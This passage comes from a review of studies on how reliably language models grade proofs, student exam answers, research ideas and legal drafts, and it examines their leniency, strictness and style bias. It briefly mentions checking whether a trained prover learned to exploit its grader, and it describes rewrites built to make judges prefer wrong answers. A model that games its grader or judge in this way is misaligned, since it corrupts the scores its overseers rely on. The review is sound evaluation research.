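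The models in this test saw no reference solution or guidelines, so neither figure measures ProofAutoGrader's accuracy. We can't tell how much of the apparent drop in quality comes from withholding that material and how much from looking at proofs one at a time. The test also gives no partial credit when a model confuses "correct" with "almost correct". All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

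### Credit for polish

ProofAutoGrader also accepts faulty reasoning. One problem in the basic set concerns four positive numbers whose product is at most twice their sum. A model's proof used the correct fact that the sum is at least four times the fourth root of the product, but then wrongly concluded that the product is at most eight times its own fourth root. Both of these quantities are at most twice the sum, but that doesn't show which is larger. For example, 10, 3, 1 and 1 meet the condition because their product is 30 and their sum is 15, but eight times the fourth root of 30 is only about 19. The human expert gave the proof 0, while ProofAutoGrader did not flag the faulty step.

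Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of error on a larger scale in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Their dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 proofs that three language models wrote for 145 problems from six competitions. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7. Their best automatic grader, ProofGrader, has o3 mark each proof five times with a reference solution and a marking scheme, then takes the median. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. It scored 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low.

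To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs missed the experts' score by two points or more. Some proofs earned too much because their layout resembled the marking scheme. Others used an impressive framework without checking that it applied. In one, Gemini built an elaborate "height function" to order a set of paths but never verified the argument's requirement that the paths not cross. An elaborate method can therefore raise a faulty proof's score if the grader rewards the technical vocabulary without checking that the method's conditions hold.

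Other proofs scored too low, for different reasons. ProofGrader sometimes deducted marks for a bad first attempt that the model had abandoned before finding a correct proof. It also sometimes penalised one mistake twice. A valid proof using coordinates lost marks because the grader treated every step after a single mislabelled point as unproven. Ma and colleagues do not list rejection of an unexpected method among the common patterns of error. Perhaps ProofGrader's instructions to accept other methods worked, or few of the proofs used such methods.

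A grader without a reference solution would accept more bad proofs, though it might seem fairer to new methods because it would have no expected route to compare them with. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.68 points, and its scores went from almost exactly right on average to 0.92 points too high. The scores rose most for the worst proofs, which experts had scored 0 to 2. The team also read the 20 proofs on which o3's scores with and without the extra material differed most, and found that 80% combined sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error. o3 gave one proof 7 without the material and 1 with it, because it detected that a key inequality could fail only when it had the material.

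Gemini wrote the marking schemes from the official solutions, and the experts who reviewed drafts complained that partial credit usually followed the official route. For one problem, the contest's own scheme gave credit for the strength of the bound a contestant proved, whatever the method, while Gemini's scheme gave credit for completing steps of the official solution.

The experts who graded the proofs were told not to treat the scheme as a rigid checklist, but part of ProofGrader's accuracy depends on using the same scheme as they did. When o3 used new schemes, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 or 1.20 points, depending on which model wrote them. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgement while grading, which may have brought their scores closer to a machine's.

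### Allowing for other methods

ProofGrader's instructions contain a rule for unexpected methods. If a proof uses a different but valid method, the grader should match the proof's steps to steps in the marking scheme that play the same logical role and award the points for those. It should not penalise the proof for leaving out a step that its method does not need.

The two proofs that 100 is not divisible by 6 show how this might work. A scheme based on divisibility by 3 might give one mark for stating that every multiple of 6 is a multiple of 3, and another for stating that 100 is not a multiple of 3. The proof that counts sixes contains neither statement. A grader could match "sixteen sixes make 96" to the first mark, because both are facts about multiples of 6, and "which leaves 4" to the second, because both show that 100 is not a multiple of 6. The match is loose, and steps in a longer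 proof may have no natural counterpart in the scheme. The grader also has to establish that the new method is valid before applying the rule, and this was the hard part in PB-Basic-027.

Ma and colleagues compared these flexible instructions with strict ones, which tell the grader to award points only as the marking scheme specifies. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *QED-Nano* when choosing a grader for training a small proof-writing model. The table gives the average error in points.

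| Grading model | Flexible instructions | Strict instructions | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | Ma and colleagues |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | Ma and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | Ma and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.43 | 1.21 | Qu and colleagues |

The last row cannot be compared directly with the others because Qu and colleagues used different proofs and measured each score relative to the average for its problem.

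Only o3 did better with the flexible instructions. Gemini's scores were too high by an average of 0.63 points with the flexible instructions and 0.32 with the strict ones, and the strict instructions also cut o4-mini's excess by about half. Flexibility seems to have made these models more generous to bad proofs as well as good ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that stronger models can apply a marking scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need closer guidance.

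We can't tell from these averages which instructions are fairer to new methods. Suppose 1% of the proofs are sound but use a method outside the scheme, and a strict grader gives each of them 0 instead of 7. This adds only 0.07 points to its average error. Strict instructions reduced Gemini's average error by 0.11 points, so a grader could reject every unconventional proof and still have a lower average error. A fair test would need both sound and unsound proofs by unexpected methods, with the unsound ones included to catch a grader that accepts anything unusual.

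Another approach gives the grader more than one reference solution. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, collected solutions from an online forum where people post different solutions to the same olympiad problem. A language model groups these by similarity, finds the group closest to the submitted proof and uses it as the reference. It then divides the reference into main steps, distributes 7 points among them and grades the proof.

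This should help when the submitted method is unusual but someone on the forum has already used it. If the proof is new to everyone, RefGrader still compares it with the nearest familiar one. RefGrader also treats any contradiction with the reference as an error in the submission. That is valid if the reference is correct and the contradiction is real, but a language model could mistake a harmless difference, such as another choice of coordinates, for a contradiction.

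The full procedure brought scores closer to those of human graders. On proofs from two 2025 olympiads, the average error fell from 2.32 points with no reference to 2.27 with the closest reference alone, and to 1.49 when the model also wrote a rubric. It fell to 1.26 when the rubric gave points for reaching the same intermediate results as the reference, or equivalent ones. On a second set of 90 proofs, the corresponding errors were 1.76, 1.58, 1.26 and 1.20.

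Most of the improvement on the olympiad proofs therefore came from the rubric. Mahdavi and colleagues compare six versions, but none uses a randomly chosen reference, so we don't know how much finding the closest one helps. Like the figures in the table, theirs are averages over all the proofs, so they don't show whether the improvement extended to unconventional ones.

### When the grade becomes a reward

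Qu and colleagues used their grader's scores to train QED-Nano, so the grader's mistakes could affect how the model learned to write proofs. They chose the strict instructions because these agreed best with human marks on 438 proofs. Their version keeps the rule about matching a different method to equivalent steps, but the next line requires the grader to penalise any omitted rubric step automatically. These two lines conflict when a sound proof takes a new route, and an average error does not show which one the grader follows. The flexible instructions reverse the penalty rule when the method makes the step unnecessary. Qu and colleagues describe the strict instructions as rejecting solutions that deviate from the rubric.

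During training, QED-Nano writes 16 attempts at each problem, and the algorithm makes attempts that score above their average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose 14 attempts are wrong and get 0, one sound proof by the expected route gets 7, and one sound proof by a new route gets 0. The average is 0.44, and the new proof is as far below it as the wrong attempts are, so training discourages it just as strongly.

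Qu and colleagues observe that QED-Nano, like most language models, tends to calculate its way through a problem instead of looking for a structural insight. They suspect that current reinforcement learning encourages this, but they do not test whether strict grading contributes.

The team did have an experienced evaluator read a sample of the trained model's proofs, partly to check whether it had learned to exploit graders. On most problems the evaluator agreed with Gemini 3 Pro, which the team used for its final benchmark scores, though Gemini's scores were occasionally slightly higher. They disagreed widely only on a calculation-heavy solution to a 2025 IMO problem, which the evaluator rejected for an algebraic error and too many gaps. Reading the trained model's proofs can reveal bad ones that scored too well, but the sample wouldn't include good methods that the model stopped trying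 during training.

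## School students' mathematics and LLM judges

Language models wrote the proofs in the previous section, and most tests of LLM judges also use machine-written text. School students skip steps, use odd notation and stop halfway, so a judge that marks model-written work accurately may do worse on theirs. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same judges on real exam answers and synthetic answers to the same problems. The judges were generally less accurate on the students' answers, and the paper suggests that this is because students' reasoning is harder for language models to predict. The evidence for the accuracy gap is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

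### Real and synthetic answers

The real answers come from high-school exams held in September and October 2025, on topics such as trigonometry, sequences, derivatives and conic sections. Software transcribed the handwriting, and language models corrected the transcriptions and translated them into English. The researchers removed answers whose transcription errors might affect the mark, then chose 16 answers to each of 14 problems, 224 in all. Experts marked each answer step by step.

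For comparison, seven fairly small language models, instructed to answer as a high-school student, wrote another 224 answers to the same problems, and experts marked these in the same way. The two sets have a similar spread of marks, but they are not content-matched pairs because their reasoning differs as well as their form.

Each judge received the problem, the answer and a reference solution showing how many marks a student had earned by each step. The table gives each judge's mean squared error (the average squared difference between its marks and the experts') and the share of answers on which its mark differed from the experts' by at least two points.

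| Judge | Squared error, students | Squared error, synthetic | Two or more points out, students | Two or more points out, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 1.42 | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 1.24 | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 2.55 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 7.12 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

The abstract gives a squared error of about 1.17 for synthetic answers, which does not match any judge in the results table. The published counts for Qwen and DeepSeek on the synthetic set add up to 218 and 219 answers, not 224. These discrepancies are too small to explain the gap for the first three judges. DeepSeek has hardly any gap because it marks both sets inaccurately.

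An ambiguous mark scheme is also an unlikely explanation. A second person marked 50 of the students' answers without seeing the first marks, and gave the same mark to 82% of them. The two markers never differed by two points or more. Gemini matched the expert's mark on only 37.7% of the students' answers.

Language models can do better on other school mathematics. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) tested models on answers to mock GCSEs, the exams that students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two examiners had marked each of the 6,013 mathematics answers, 44% of which included handwriting. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical marks, the best model's agreement with the examiners averaged 0.86, against 0.84 between the examiners themselves. All three researchers work for Medly AI, and the data came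 from the company's own mock exams. Many of the questions were also worth only a mark or two, whereas the problems that Mao and colleagues print as examples are worth 14, which leaves more room to disagree about a missing step.

### How predictable the mistakes are

To look for a cause, Mao and colleagues split the passages that had lost marks, 278 from students and 328 from the synthetic answers, into steps. They then measured how well a small language model, Qwen3-8B, could predict each step from the ones before it, a measure they call logical likelihood.

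Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If C is the text of the passage so far and s is the step that the student actually wrote next, then

LL(s) = the largest value of p(t | C) for any token t in s.

Here p(t | C) is the probability that t comes immediately after C, even if t appears later in the step. The score of a passage is the score of its most predictable step.

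Suppose a student writes "3x + 1 = 10" and then "3x = 9". The probe model might give a probability of 0.2 to "3", 0.1 to "x", 0.05 to "=" and 0.01 to "9", so the step scores 0.2. If the student had written "So 3x = 9" and the model gave "So" a probability of 0.4, the step would score 0.4, although the algebra is the same.

The average was 0.11 for students' mistakes and 0.33 for synthetic ones. Probe models from two other families gave similar results. The gap also appeared in perplexity, a standard measure of surprise that uses every token in the step, so the gap does not depend on the unusual formula. Students' mistakes seem to be harder for language models to predict.

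It is less clear that the models assign these steps a low likelihood because of the students' logic. When a language model rewrote the steps in textbook style, their average likelihood fell from 0.11 to 0.06. Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that style does not explain the gap between student and synthetic steps, since more formal wording did not make the students' steps look like synthetic ones. But the test held the logic constant only if the rewrites preserved the reasoning. In that case, the change of style alone nearly halved the likelihood, which is therefore too sensitive to style to isolate the effect of the logic.

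The researchers also converted the mistakes into vectors, so that passages with similar meanings were close together. The synthetic mistakes were more tightly clustered, and their average distance to their nearest neighbours was 0.65 times the students'. Some of this is probably due to how the synthetic set was made. Two of the models answered each problem once at a randomness setting of 0 and once at 0.2, which will often produce nearly the same mistake twice. When Mao and colleagues left out the Qwen models' answers, the ratio rose to 0.85, so more than half of the difference disappeared.

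Neither analysis links surprise to bad marking. Mao and colleagues do not report whether judges made larger errors on the less predictable answers, which would be the most direct test of their explanation. Both analyses also cover only passages that lost marks. The sample would not include a student's sound but unexpected step, so we can't use the likelihoods to infer how a judge treats one.

### Attempts to improve the marking

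Mao and colleagues tried several ways to improve the marking of students' answers, but the three described here increased Gemini's large errors. With the original prompt, Gemini's mark was wrong by at least two points on 28.7% of answers. The figure rose to 33.9% when Gemini was told to continue any unfinished reasoning in the student's own direction before marking, to 34.8% when it was asked to check every step explicitly, and to 31.2% when several copies of the model voted.

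Voting helps only if the errors vary from one attempt to the next. In an example from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a model marked the same proof 16 times and gave it 7 every time, while the human mark was 5.

Showing each judge two marked answers to the same problem, one with a high score and one with a low score, made little difference. With these examples, Gemini's marks were still wrong by at least two points on 26.0% of students' answers. The share for synthetic answers rose from 12.8% to 17.9%, so the gap between the two sets narrowed mainly because Gemini got worse at marking synthetic answers.

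None of the new prompts included an instruction to mark more strictly. The original prompt included an instruction to credit correct reasoning "even if presentation could be improved", and the two rewritten prompts kept this line. The one about continuing unfinished work also included an instruction to interpret anything ambiguous as charitably as possible. The experts, however, deducted marks for steps that students had left out. Telling the judges to do the same would have better tested whether they needed clearer directions.

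The last attempt concerned style. The researchers had a language model rewrite 72 students' answers that a judge had misgraded by at least two points, using standard notation, numbered steps and formal wording. They told it to keep every error and omission. The judge was still at least two points out on 88.9% of the rewritten answers and exactly right on 2.8%.

Untidy presentation was therefore probably not the main cause of these errors. Even the eight marks that improved may not have improved because of the rewriting. The judge had done badly on all 72 answers the first time, so a few marks would probably have improved if it had marked the unchanged text again. Mao and colleagues do not report that comparison.

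The test also provides little evidence on whether judges penalise untidy but sound work, because the researchers chose answers by the size of the marking error, whether the mark was too high or too low. If a judge had credited a step that the student never wrote, a faithful rewrite would still lack that step, and the judge could make the same mistake again.

### Marks that were too high

Mao and colleagues investigated why Gemini's score was off by at least two points in 64 cases. A language model suggested a category for each case, and experts corrected the suggestions.

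- Error severity, with 26 cases, covers disagreements about how much a slip should cost, especially when later work follows correctly from it.
- Logical rigour, with 20, covers gaps in an argument that the expert penalised and Gemini overlooked.
- Process norms, with 18, covers missing steps, undefined variables and non-standard layout.
- Insight recognition, with none, covers disagreements about a valid method outside the mark scheme.

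The first three categories in the instructions for sorting the cases all describe a strict human and a lenient judge. Either nearly all of Gemini's large errors were too lenient, or the experts had to put its overly harsh marks into categories that did not fit. Mao and colleagues do not report how many marks were too high and how many too low. They say that non-standard formatting and skipped steps "confused" the judge, but their definition of process norms describes a judge that ignored these flaws because the general idea or final answer was right.

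Gemini gave too many marks to all four answers printed as examples in the paper. The experts gave them 2, 1, 9 and 5 out of 14, while Gemini gave them 11, 7, 14 and 10. Gemini was off by five or more marks on only 2.2% of the students' answers, or about five answers, so these four are probably most of its worst errors. They would account for about a quarter of its total squared error on the students' work.

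In the first example, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini spotted the mistake but gave credit for later work that followed from the wrong function, while the expert gave almost no credit for anything after the mistake. The marks differed because Gemini applied a more generous rule, which some teachers would also apply, not because it lost track of the student's reasoning. Mao and colleagues conclude from two of the examples that the problem lies less in finding errors than in deciding how many marks to deduct for them. This conclusion fits poorly with their suggestion that surprising logic misleads the judge.

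#### An alternative method

The second example does involve an unconventional method. A sequence starts with the number t, and each later term is one more than three times the sum of all earlier terms. The student must find the values of t for which the sequence is geometric, meaning that each term is the same multiple of the one before. The answer is t = 1, which gives 1, 4, 16 and so on.

The student worked with the running totals instead of the individual terms. If Sₙ is the sum of the first n terms, the rule becomes Sₙ₊₁ = 4Sₙ + 1. The student substituted the standard formula for the sum of a geometric sequence with first term a and ratio q, which gives

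4a(1 − qⁿ) + (1 − q) = a(1 − qⁿ⁺¹),

then wrote "Solving gives: a = 1" and left the second part of the question blank.

The missing algebra is short. Collecting the terms gives (3a + 1 − q) + a(q − 4)qⁿ = 0. This must hold for every n, so q must be 4 and a must be 1. The student should also have ruled out q = 1, for which the sum formula does not work, and confirmed that t = 1 gives a geometric sequence. The argument is incomplete, but the method is valid and the answer is right.

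Gemini described the method as "an efficient alternative to the reference method" and gave 7 marks, while the expert gave 1. Mao and colleagues classified the case under process norms because the student skipped required steps. But their definition of insight recognition includes cases where the human marker or the mark scheme fails to credit a valid alternative. This case arguably fits, so the count of zero for that category may be slightly too low. If the expert was too harsh, the study counted an LLM judge's recognition of an unconventional method as an error.

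Gemini's over-marking does not seem to be limited to students' work. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had seven models mark AI-written proofs of university-level problems. The most lenient, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2% of them. Human experts, who were told to give full marks to valid proofs that did not follow the reference solution, passed 67.7%.

Mao and colleagues' published results combine sound and unsound answers, so we can't tell whether the LLM judges penalise sound work. A simple further analysis of the data could show this. Experts gave 68 of the students' answers more than 80% of the available marks. Researchers could take the answers in this group that received full marks, count how often each judge marked them down, and compare those that used the expected method with those that did not.

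### Teaching assistants in a proof course

*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) offers some evidence of marks that were too low. It compares a language model with teaching assistants in an undergraduate computer science course on economics and computing. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and an LLM system each marked 30 students' answers to a hard proof question with five linked parts. In the LLM system, two copies of OpenAI's o3-mini proposed marks and a third copy chose between them.

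Unlike the Georgia essay test, the course marked solution quality separately from writing quality. On solution quality, the two assistants chose the same grade level 86.7% of the time, while the LLM system agreed with the graduates 67.3% of the time and with the undergraduates 62.7%. On the last part of the question, the assistants agreed with each other 93.3% of the time, but the LLM system agreed with either group only 33.3% of the time.

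The researchers read the cases where the grades differed and found that the LLM system often identified real mistakes but penalised them more heavily than the assistants did. It also lowered grades when students skipped steps that the course allowed them to skip. Sometimes it compared a proof with the instructor's solution and lowered the grade because the approach was very different, despite an instruction in the prompt, partly in capitals, that the two did not have to match.

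This last observation is closer to the complaint about unconventional methods than anything in Mao and colleagues' results. But Mahinpei and colleagues do not say how often it happened or whether the proofs were otherwise sound. Their study also covers one question in one course and used a model the course had chosen in spring 2025.

The tests the researchers used to choose a prompt give a rough idea of how o3-mini graded correct work. When it had the instructor's solution, its grade for solution quality matched the human marker's on only 52% of long proofs without mistakes (95% interval: 30% to 73%). A proof without mistakes should get the top grade, so o3-mini's grade was presumably too low in most of the other cases. The researchers used only two long-answer problems. When the prompt contained a marked example instead of the instructor's solution, agreement on these proofs fell to 5%.

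Agreement was 48% without the instructor's solution, almost the same as with it, so these figures do not suggest that the solution made o3-mini harsher towards correct proofs in general. It could still have made o3-mini harsher towards unusual methods while helping it mark more conventional proofs, and the average would not show this.

A model's instructions also affect how harshly it marks. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) tested six model configurations on 28 students' discrete mathematics exams. Their first prompt required complete justification, and the models sometimes marked valid partial reasoning too harshly. A second prompt allowed credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or wording, and it reduced the average error per question for all six configurations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error, for example, fell from 2.48 points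 to 1.88.

The more generous marks did not always rank the students better. The correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's total exam scores and the human ones fell from 0.58 to 0.34. With 28 students, that drop could be partly chance, and Sapkota and Murshed had no second set of human marks to show how much people would have disagreed. Still, some of the improvement in average error may have come from giving everyone more marks.

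Like RefGrader, the system described in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) allows for different valid methods. It does this by using more than one mark scheme for the same problem.

Mahinpei and colleagues' observation about unfamiliar approaches would be easy to test in a similar way. A researcher could have the model mark a correct proof that uses an unusual method twice, once with the instructor's solution and once with a reference solution that uses the student's method. If, over many such proofs, the model consistently gave higher grades with the matching solution, it would be penalising students for departing from the reference. As with the olympiad graders, a fair test would also need flawed proofs.

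## The same idea in different prose

Students' answers differ from machine-written ones in reasoning as well as wording, so the tests on exam papers can't show how much wording alone affects a judge. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to hold the reasoning fixed by rewriting 600 research ideas in a range of styles, and had LLM judges score every version. Automated research systems use such judges to choose which machine-generated ideas to test, so a judge that favours one style could lead to money being spent on the wrong experiments.

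### Fifteen versions of each idea

The ideas came from papers at two leading machine-learning conferences and ranged from mathematics to economics. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the variants, and the resulting benchmark, SciStyleBench, has 15 versions of each idea:

- Three are neutral: the original text, a paraphrase, and a plain version without rhetoric.
- Five change the style. They are verbose, visionary, overconfident, or stress the idea's novelty or its practical uses.
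- Three change the substance. A "hollow" version keeps the persuasive wording but loses the support for the idea, a flawed version has a logical weakness, and an enriched version has more content.
- Four combine these changes, for example by presenting a flawed idea with great confidence.

Suppose the idea is for a model to predict its own mistakes, so that people can check the answers most likely to be wrong. A visionary version might open with the coming age of trustworthy machines and then make the same proposal. An overconfident version might claim that the method will catch the mistakes, while the plain version claims only that it should catch some. The overconfident version draws a stronger conclusion from the same evidence, so a judge would be right to score it lower for rigour. The verbose versions add detail, which can also change the content.

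Two annotators compared 320 of the rewrites with their sources. They thought that 93.1% preserved the scientific substance and 90.9% were as good as the source. The published breakdown covers only 240 of the pairs and leaves out the versions that stress only novelty or only practical uses. In the breakdown, the annotators judged 95% of the paraphrases to be as good as the source, but only 82.5% of the versions that combined vision, novelty and practical uses. A fair judge would therefore still give the two texts in some pairs different scores.

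### The three measures

The table gives invented scores out of 10 for nine versions of one idea.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain | 6 |
| Paraphrase | 6 |
| Visionary | 7 |
| Overconfident | 5 |
| Enriched | 7 |
| Hollow | 6 |
| Flawed | 5 |
| Hollow, in visionary prose | 7 |
| Flawed, in overconfident prose | 5 |

The Style Bias Index compares each restyled version with the paraphrase. If s, r and p are the scores of the restyled, paraphrased and plain versions, the index is the average of

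|(s − p) − (r − p)|, which simplifies to |s − r|.

The plain version's score cancels out. In the example, the visionary and overconfident versions are each one point away from the paraphrase, so the index is 1. The actual index also averages separate scores for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of comparisons in which the version with better content scores higher. The enriched version outscores the plain one, and the plain one outscores the flawed one but ties with the hollow one. A tie counts as a failure, so the rate is 2 out of 3.

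The Adversarial Win Rate measures how often a good idea in plain prose beats a weak idea in persuasive prose. The plain version beats the flawed idea written confidently but loses to the hollow idea written in a visionary style, so the rate is 1 out of 2.

The index means little without the other two measures, because a judge that gave every text a 6 would have a perfect index of 0. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, came close to this. It had an index of 0.08 when it also received a fixed set of background literature, but it never scored the better idea higher in either kind of comparison.

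### Scores and shortlists

Across four general-purpose judges, the index averaged 0.57, the substance rate 50% and the adversarial rate 55%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, accounts for much of this poor performance. Without it, the averages would be 0.43, 62% and 70%.

Random variation alone could produce an index of about 0.57, even if style had no effect on the judges' scores. If a judge's scores varied at random with a standard deviation of half a point, its index would be about 0.56. Scoring a second paraphrase of each idea would show how much any rewording changes the scores, but Ji and colleagues report no such baseline. They also don't state how many points the scoring scale has, so half a point is hard to interpret.

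The index also doesn't show which styles gained and which lost, because it leaves out the direction of each change. In the example above, one style gains a point and the other loses one. Ji and colleagues do not report an average gain or loss for each style, but they do report that clarity and feasibility scores moved most, by 1.19 and 0.70 points. If these figures come from the same data as the overall average, the other three scores moved by about 0.3 points each. A change in the clarity score is reasonable, since a verbose text may be harder to follow. The change in feasibility is harder to defend, because an experiment costs the same however its proposer describes it.

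When the judges also received the titles and abstracts of 50 related papers, the average index for the four general-purpose judges fell from 0.73 to 0.32. But the substance rate also fell, from 54% to 44%, which suggests that the scores became more uniform but no better.

To test whether style could affect which ideas get funded, the researchers ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared the top of each list with the top of the plain ranking. Membership of the top 5 changed by 4.6% and of the top 30 by 15.9%, or about five ideas. Random variation in the scores may explain some of these changes. However, every idea in a ranking had the same style, so a style that added a point to every idea would have left the list unchanged. Real proposals come in different styles, and a judge that favoured one style could change the shortlist much more.

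### Warning the judge about style

Ji and colleagues also built a correction module, a small language model that processes each idea before the judge does. It labels the style, estimates how far the text is from neutral, and generates an instruction for the judge, such as not to reward rhetorical elaboration. They left the judge unchanged and trained the module so that the judge would give the same scores with the module's labels as with the correct ones.

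With the module, the average index fell from 0.57 to 0.50, the substance rate rose from 50% to 76%, and the adversarial rate rose from 55% to 90%. The results differed between judges. The table gives each judge's results without and with the module, averaged over the three background settings.

| Judge | Style Bias Index | Substance rate | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 14% → 57% | 12% → 94% |
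| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 80% → 89% | 90% → 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 46% → 88% | 57% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 62% → 69% | 63% → 83% |

The index fell for the two smaller judges and rose for the two larger ones. Without Llama, the average would have risen slightly, from 0.43 to 0.46. The larger judges may simply have started using more of the scale, which would make all their scores shift more, including those that should shift.

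A judge could also score 100% on the adversarial rate by marking down all persuasive prose, because the weak idea in each pair is always the one written persuasively. Something like this seems to have happened when a general-purpose language model supplied the style labels in place of the trained module. Qwen3.5-4B's adversarial rate rose to 100%, but its index doubled to 1.28 and its substance rate fell from 80% to 50%. A better test would include pairs in which the good idea is written persuasively and the weak one plainly.

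Simply asking the judges to consider the influence of style made little difference. The average index was 0.58, and the other two rates rose by less than five percentage points.

### Markdown against plain prose

The formatting test in *Judging the Judges* is simpler, because the judge compares two versions of an answer and may call a tie. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions in both markdown and plain prose, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. The style score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. It was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. If Gemini 2.5 Pro never called a tie, its score would mean it chose markdown 88% of the time.

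The preference for markdown depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics, but their scores for creative writing were only +0.25 and 0. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing, with a score of −0.45. Each subject had only ten questions, but the pattern makes sense if headings and lists help a reader follow a calculation more than a story. Some of the judges' preference might then reflect a real advantage.

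To test this, the study's author and a volunteer each chose between markdown and prose in 30 pairs. They chose markdown only slightly more often, and they agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. So these two readers did not clearly share the strong preference of four of the five judges.

Two annotators are too few to show what most people would prefer. Their figures also combine all the subjects, so they could have strongly preferred markdown for mathematics. They also answered a slightly different question, about which text they would rather read and use. Someone may find a formatted answer easier to use without thinking its reasoning is any better.

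A judge that always picks markdown when two answers have the same content may still give formatting very little weight, because it may use formatting only to break ties. To measure that weight, a researcher has to make the judge choose between an answer in markdown and a plain-text answer with better content.

#### Attempts to reduce the preference

*Judging the Judges* compared several ways of making the verdicts more reliable. One was to ask the judge to analyse the answers step by step before choosing, which reduced the style score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has superficially attractive features, the same instruction raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% and GPT-4o's and Llama's by 3 to 4 percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed the same.

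Showing each pair in both orders, and calling a tie when the verdicts disagreed, changed the style scores by at most 0.06. This is expected, because swapping two answers does not change their formatting. A third method combined the swap with step-by-step analysis and a rubric. It raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on another benchmark from 58% to 69.5%, but Claude's style score also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73, so better agreement with people doesn't guarantee less style bias.

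The study recommends converting both answers to the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but tests neither method. Conversion would remove the formatting cue, though a table or a piece of code may lose some of its meaning when rewritten as prose.

### Polished answers that are wrong

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attractive features can lead judges to prefer a wrong answer. It used JudgeBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively right. A language model rewrote the wrong answer to include features that judges tend to favour, such as an air of novelty, while keeping it wrong. The average error rate of seven fairly small judges rose from 42.5% to 49.4%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The rise was largest in mathematics, at 11.1 percentage points.

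A few rewrites accidentally corrected a wrong answer. In a sample, the share of pairs whose answers matched rose from 6.6% to 8.5%, too small a change to explain the average result. The rewrites may also have changed the argument, so the study can't show that polished style alone swayed the judges.

Lai and colleagues then kept 1,178 rewrites that had fooled another model in both orders, and tried them on five stronger judges. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, and the best judge 20.4%. Because the researchers picked the most misleading rewrites, these rates do not measure how often such judges err in ordinary use. The gap between the judges suggests that some resist misleading prose much better than others.

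Training on similar rewrites slightly lowered the error rates of two small judges on a separate benchmark, from 14.3% to 13.3% for one and from 21.5% to 20.3% for the other. Training on the same data without the rewrites made both judges worse.

#### The Polish law exam

This kind of error can be much larger when the judge has to assess specialised reasoning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the qualifying exam of the Polish National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, a candidate receives the facts of a case and drafts a judgment. The official committee and GPT-4o each marked the models' drafts. Substance counts for 90 marks and language for 10, and the pass mark is 50. The table gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

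| Author of the draft | Use of legal provisions (of 30) | Language (of 10) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0, 28 | 7, 8 | 37, 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0, 28 | 7, 8 | 30, 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 0, 28 | 3, 8 | 8, 85 |

The committee would have disqualified all three for fundamental errors. Claude's draft cited legal articles that do not exist, and GPT-4.1's dealt with a problem that was not in the case. Yet GPT-4.1's draft looked so much like a real judgment that it seemed legally valid to the committee members until they read it closely.

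Karp and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o overvalued style. This is plausible for the two drafts that read well, but GPT-4o also gave 85 marks to Bielik's draft, which the committee found so terse that it was incomprehensible. Good style can't explain that mark. GPT-4o may have been unable to check the law, or may have given high marks to anything resembling a judgment. Its totals differ by only 5 marks, while the committee's differ by 29. OpenReviewer similarly gave nearly the same score to good and bad ideas.

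The study covers only one case, three drafts and one judge, GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The committee also knew that language models had written the drafts, which may have made it harsher, though its members denied this. GPT-4o was not given a sound draft by a human candidate to mark. If it had given such a draft about 90 too, we would know that it could not tell good legal reasoning from bad.

### Separate marks for clarity

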